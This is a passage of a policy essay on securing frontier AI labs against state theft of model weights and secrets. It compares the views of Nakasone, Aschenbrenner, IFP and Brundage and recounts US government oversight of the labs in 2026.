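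OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta are probably all reacting to the same threat, so Nakasone may not be behind all of OpenAI's changes. Mahairas did arrive 14 months after Nakasone joined the board, and the new offices sound a bit like an intelligence agency's, but the other two companies have done much the same without him. Anthropic has recruited from the intelligence community for jobs that involve watching its own staff for risks, and its national security advisory council includes David Cohen, who was twice deputy director of the CIA. Before its stock market listing in November 2026, Anthropic warned investors that people using false identities had been applying to work there. Meta keeps its Superintelligence Lab in a building that other employees can't enter.

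Nakasone may still have made OpenAI act sooner or spend more, and his name may help it recruit. The board's discussions are private, so outsiders can't tell. A rating around SL3 doesn't show that he has failed, since nobody knows what the rating would be without him, and one director can't make a company accept slower research.

His seat on the Safety and Security Committee gives him a say over security, but the committee's best-known power, to delay a release, does little to prevent theft. A thief can copy a model's weights as soon as they exist, which may be months before the committee decides whether the public can use the model.

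## Must government take charge of lab security, as Leopold Aschenbrenner argued?

Leopold Aschenbrenner worked on AI safety at OpenAI until the company fired him in early 2024. That June he published *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays arguing that American companies might build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people, by about 2027. In one chapter, *Lock Down the Labs*, he argues that the companies can't keep such a system from China without the government's help.

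Aschenbrenner thinks private companies could probably resist ordinary industrial spying on their own if they copied the habits of secretive hedge funds, but would need the government once China made stealing AGI its top priority and spent billions of dollars on it. He cites an unnamed security expert who estimated that China could probably still take the weights after an all-out private effort. Getting the odds below 10 per cent would take "more or less, a government project".

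One anonymous estimate is weak evidence, though RAND's view that SL5 would probably need help from the national security community supports the same conclusion. Aschenbrenner's own reasons are stronger. Only a government can put employees through intrusive vetting and threaten them with prison for leaking, and the NSA knows far more than any company about how states break in. He admits that the government's own record is imperfect, and his list of successful hacks includes the theft of 22 million security-clearance files from the US government.

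### What he wants to protect, and how

Aschenbrenner's proposals for AGI-level security include:

- data centres with no connection to outside networks, guarded like the most secure military bases
- researchers working only in SCIFs, the sealed rooms where officials handle classified material
- security clearances, constant monitoring and less freedom to leave
- approval from several people before anyone runs code
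- regular test attacks by the NSA or a similar agency

Aschenbrenner wants the same protection for the data centres that run finished models as for those that train them. This is hard to reconcile with how the labs make money, since a data centre cut off from the internet can't answer ChatGPT's users. The full list of security measures makes sense for a model that a lab keeps to itself or supplies only to the government.

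Model weights were not Aschenbrenner's most urgent concern in 2024. He thought that stealing GPT-4, then OpenAI's best-known model, would do little for China, but that labs had to start early because secure data centres take years to design and build. War on the Rocks (2025) made the same point about lead times. He most feared the theft of a model able to do AI research by itself, which could wipe out any American lead.

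Aschenbrenner wrote that algorithmic secrets needed protection "starting yesterday" because researchers were already working out the methods that would lead to AGI. He said thousands of people had access to the most important secrets, and some talked about them at parties. He estimated that keeping these secrets could be worth as much to the United States as having 10 to 100 times as much computing power. By comparison, he thought American export controls on chips raised Chinese labs' computing costs perhaps threefold.

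The estimate depends on how long the American lead is. Aschenbrenner assumed that better methods improve efficiency by a factor of about 3.2 a year. At that rate, a two-year lead in unshared methods is equivalent to having 10 times the computing power, and a four-year lead is equivalent to having 100 times. Raschka's comparison of public models suggests a lead of only three months, which would be equivalent to having about a third more computing power. The true figure may be higher, because Aschenbrenner also expected gains that this rate leaves out.

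Aschenbrenner could reply that the American lead is short because the secrets leaked. In June 2024 he predicted that American labs would leak the key breakthroughs to China within 12 to 24 months. That period is over, and Chinese developers have kept up, as he said they would if security didn't improve. But distillation and their own research could also explain this. DeepSeek's reasoning model used an approach similar to one OpenAI had demonstrated a few months earlier, and it helps competent researchers a lot to know that an approach works. The prediction may have come true, but nobody outside the intelligence services can check.

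### His dismissal from OpenAI

Aschenbrenner says OpenAI fired him for raising these concerns internally. He had written a memo on the company's security and shared it with the board after what he calls a major security incident. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's summary in *OpenAI 8 The Right to Warn*, human resources gave him a formal warning for this and told him that worrying about Chinese espionage was racist and unconstructive.

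In an interview quoted in NDTV's *Ex-OpenAI Employee Reveals Reason For Getting Fired*, Aschenbrenner said OpenAI had made it very explicit that the memo was a major reason for firing him. He also said managers were unhappy because the board had pressed them about security. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the concerns he raised internally and with the board were not the reason he was fired.

Woo and Palazzolo of The Information had reported earlier that OpenAI fired Aschenbrenner and another researcher for allegedly leaking information. Transformer's *OpenAI employee says he was fired for raising security concerns to board* reports that he denies sharing anything sensitive. He says he sent a document to outside researchers for comments, which was common at the company, and that he took precautions.

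Aschenbrenner and OpenAI agree that he took his security worries to the board but disagree about whether that led to his dismissal. If it did, that is evidence against leaving security to the companies, because employees who report weaknesses are one of their cheapest defences. But it is his word against OpenAI's, and a company that takes leaks seriously will sometimes fire people for them.

### How he differs from Nakasone

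Nakasone and Aschenbrenner agree that China will try to steal from American AI companies and that the companies can't deal with this alone. Aschenbrenner is much more alarmed. He gives a deadline after which the damage would be irreversible, while Nakasone speaks of a long contest in which the United States is falling behind. Only Aschenbrenner says whether weights or algorithmic secrets need protecting first.

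Nakasone and Aschenbrenner disagree most about who should be in charge. Nakasone wants companies to work closely with agencies but still make their own decisions. Aschenbrenner also starts from cooperation, but several of his measures would take decisions away from the companies, including whom they hire and where their staff work. Nakasone hasn't publicly proposed anything like that for AI labs.

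OpenAI appointed Nakasone only days after Aschenbrenner's essays came out, and some people connected the two events. *OpenAI appoints Retired U.S. Army General Paul M. Nakasone*, a post on the forum LessWrong, left open whether the essays had influenced the decision and welcomed the attention to security either way. Several commenters thought military contracts were a likelier motive. The timing doesn't show that the essays had any effect, and companies usually take longer than that to recruit a director. If Aschenbrenner's account of the memo is accurate, directors had been asking about security well before the essays appeared. Nakasone and Aschenbrenner don't seem to have debated in public.

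### Nationalisation or a government programme

Three months before Aschenbrenner's essays, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen went further and wrote that OpenAI "must be immediately nationalized". He called the labs' security the equivalent of Swiss cheese and said he assumed China was already downloading all their research and code every night. Aschenbrenner quotes this assumption, for which Andreessen gave no evidence.

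But Andreessen didn't want nationalisation. Hetzner (2024), in *Marc Andreessen says OpenAI is the ‘security equivalent of swiss cheese’*, reports that he was mocking OpenAI and its investors for defending secrecy. He was arguing that if AI really were like the atomic bomb, nobody would leave it with a startup, so people who oppose a government takeover should stop making the comparison. This is a fair challenge to companies that describe their work as decisive for national security while protecting it like ordinary software. It works less well against Aschenbrenner, who accepts the comparison and most of what follows from it.

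The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, has a more practical proposal, written partly by people behind RAND's security levels. The White House would coordinate a two-to-three-year "sprint" to develop what a lab would need for SL5. The NSA, Cyber Command and the CIA would attack important AI systems every quarter, using previously unknown software flaws, physical break-ins and insiders' credentials. Intelligence agencies would collect information on threats to AI companies and speed up security clearances so that key staff could read it.

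IFP also wants the government to build SL5 data centres at a cost of tens of billions of dollars. The government would own them, and public-private partnerships would run them, much as contractors run the Energy Department's national laboratories. The first would be small pilot sites that could run models but not train large ones. A lab could move a model to one of these sites if it found after training that the model was too dangerous to keep in an ordinary data centre, although the weights would already have spent some time in the ordinary one.

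War on the Rocks reports that some labs, lobbyists and conservatives reply that companies have every reason to protect their own property. IFP answers that a company bears only part of the damage. If a foreign service plants a hidden flaw in a model for use in a future war, the company's profits don't suffer in peacetime. Competition also discourages any one lab from improving its security before the others do. Both arguments justify public money and common rules, but neither requires the government to own a lab.

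IFP presents its programme as a way to keep options open, because developing the tools doesn't slow anyone's research and the country can decide later whether to use them. This makes the programme easier for the labs to accept, but it postpones the hardest decision, which is when a model is important enough to lock away. IFP may also be optimistic about time. A former member of Anthropic's security staff said in a talk, *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, that SL5 could take five years of research and development.

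In *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* (November 2026), Feldman, Xiao and Dagher call on Washington to treat the labs' security as "a national security responsibility, not a private business decision". Their position is closer to Aschenbrenner's than to that of Nakasone, who leaves more of the decision with the companies.

### What strict security would cost

Other critics doubt that strict security is worth the trouble. Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, discussed "AI security doomerism" with Chris Rohlf, a security engineer at Meta, in The AI Policy Podcast's *AI, Cybersecurity, and Securing Model Weights with Miles Brundage and Chris Rohlf* (2025). By "security doomers", Brundage means people who think that labs can't stop sophisticated state attackers, or that trying to would slow research too much. A security doomer may therefore share Aschenbrenner's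 pessimism about labs' defences but favour less drastic action.

In *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*, Brundage concedes much of the doomers' case, including that attackers need to succeed only once and that no lab could accept measures that made its research 50 per cent slower. But he thinks labs can protect weights in particular, because the files are huge and hardly anyone needs direct access to them. He compares them to the private keys that secure internet traffic. Those keys are worth billions of dollars and billions of people rely on them, yet their owners routinely keep them safe. The comparison is encouraging but imperfect, because a key is tiny and can sit in a vault, while a lab has to load its weights onto thousands of chips to serve its customers.

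Brundage would give up on protecting most algorithmic secrets, since a researcher can pass one on in a sentence or two. Aschenbrenner thinks labs can defend them because perhaps only dozens of people need to know the details of a given breakthrough. He points to trading firms, which keep strategies secret even though an hour's conversation could give them away. However, many trading firms make departing staff wait months before joining a rival, and California, where most leading labs are, doesn't enforce such restrictions. Brundage seems more realistic about secrets that many researchers use every day. For a new method that only a small team knows, Aschenbrenner's approach could keep it secret a few months longer.

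Aschenbrenner answers the objection that strict security slows research by arguing that a national lead growing at 90 per cent of full speed is better than no lead. That comparison assumes that everything leaks without strict security and nothing leaks with it. A lab that works 10 per cent slower loses about 1.2 months a year. If Chinese labs are doing their own research, that would use up a three-month lead in two and a half years. If they depend on stolen American methods, stopping the theft would slow them much more than the security measures slow the United States. Whether he is right therefore depends on how much of China's progress comes from theft, which is what outsiders know least about.

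Aschenbrenner wants a long lead partly so that American labs have time to make powerful AI safe. But *Implications of the AI Security Gap* argues that security strong enough to keep out states would also slow safety research a lot, so labs would spend some of the extra time coping with the restrictions.

Strict security would also limit whom labs can hire. Brundage says that requiring clearances for everyone at a frontier lab isn't viable, because so many essential researchers aren't American citizens. According to Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*, Trump administration officials in 2026 floated barring foreign employees of American labs from frontier models, but dropped the idea after the industry objected. A presidential memorandum that June instead offered willing companies help with vetting their staff. Labs lose far fewer people by vetting individuals than by excluding whole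 nationalities, and vetting also covers American citizens whom a foreign service might recruit. But vetting can still fail. A check when Google hired Linwei Ding might have found nothing, because he began copying the company's files about three years after he joined.

Another worry is that if a government clears the staff, guards the buildings and owns the data centres, it could also decide who uses the most capable models and for what. *Against Aschenbrenner* adds that describing AI as a matter of national survival encourages the race he warns about, since rival governments will respond in kind. This is a weak objection to guarding weights, because China's intelligence services were stealing technology long before he wrote, but a stronger one to handing the whole field to the military.

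### Partnership with the government in 2026

Nakasone favors partnership between the government and AI companies, which suffered a setback in early 2026 when the Pentagon declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk" and President Trump said the government would blacklist the company. According to Axios' *Not a supply chain risk*, Nakasone told a conference in March that the label was wrong and that the country needed Anthropic, OpenAI and all the other model companies as partners. He feared that singling out one American company could undo the Pentagon's decades of work to build trust in Silicon Valley.

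This is one of his more convincing statements, because it went against the immediate interests of OpenAI, whose board he sits on. OpenAI competes with Anthropic and had just agreed to supply models for the Pentagon's classified systems. In June the dispute affected the NSA, which he used to run. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* that some NSA staff could no longer use one of Anthropic's most capable models. So the government had made it harder for its own experts to work with a company it also wanted to protect.

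Also in June, government action made two leading American models unavailable worldwide for 18 days, as Rasser (2026) describes in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*. The Commerce Department had imposed export controls on Anthropic's models and lifted them on 30 June after two weeks of negotiation. A company that has been through this has reason to be careful about what it tells the government, including about its own security problems.

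The government's role grew anyway. In August, *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that the NSA was taking a key part in a new voluntary testing programme. By October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) was calling the administration's unpublished framework for AI models a de facto licensing system.

VandeHei (2026) reported on 6 December in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew and sometimes slows them down. He compared this to "a secret regulatory regime" and wrote that the administration had rejected or pulled back several models. He didn't name the models or his sources, so it is hard to judge how often this happens or why.

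The same article links the oversight to theft. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had told the government that their AI was making unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break encryption. Intelligence officials feared, among other things, that China could steal the work, and the administration asked the labs to pause it. A pause prevents the theft of results a lab hasn't yet obtained, but it doesn't protect the weights of the models that were making the progress, which the labs still guard themselves. The government was mainly restricting what the labs build, whereas Aschenbrenner and IFP wanted it to help protect their work.

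The NSA is considering stricter rules, according to a Reuters report in Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026). People in the AI industry would need security clearances for sensitive work on cryptography, and the NSA would get a first look at any significant code-breaking result. This would apply Aschenbrenner's approach to a single subject. OpenAI's Sam Altman supports the government's right to decide in this area. Such a narrow rule is easier to justify than clearances for a whole company, because a working attack on common encryption would be valuable to any intelligence service and takes little space to write down.

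Even so, the problems that Brundage predicted have already appeared. One of Reuters' sources said the pause had set Anthropic back nearly two months, and pointed to estimates that Chinese models are only 90 days behind. Another said that some foreign cryptographers could lose access to their own work if the government classifies it. Christopher Soghoian, an independent security expert, thinks the effort will fail because foreign companies will do the research anyway. "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math," he said. The effort will probably fail within a few years, but a delay of some months could still give banks and software companies time to replace the weak encryption.

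The secrecy may be harder to defend than the oversight. At the March conference, Nakasone said the NSA needs the public to trust that its surveillance strictly follows the law, and that lawmakers should think about how to monitor the military's use of AI. The same reasoning applies if the NSA can also hold back a company's model, and Congress can't easily check those decisions when the administration hasn't published the rules for them.
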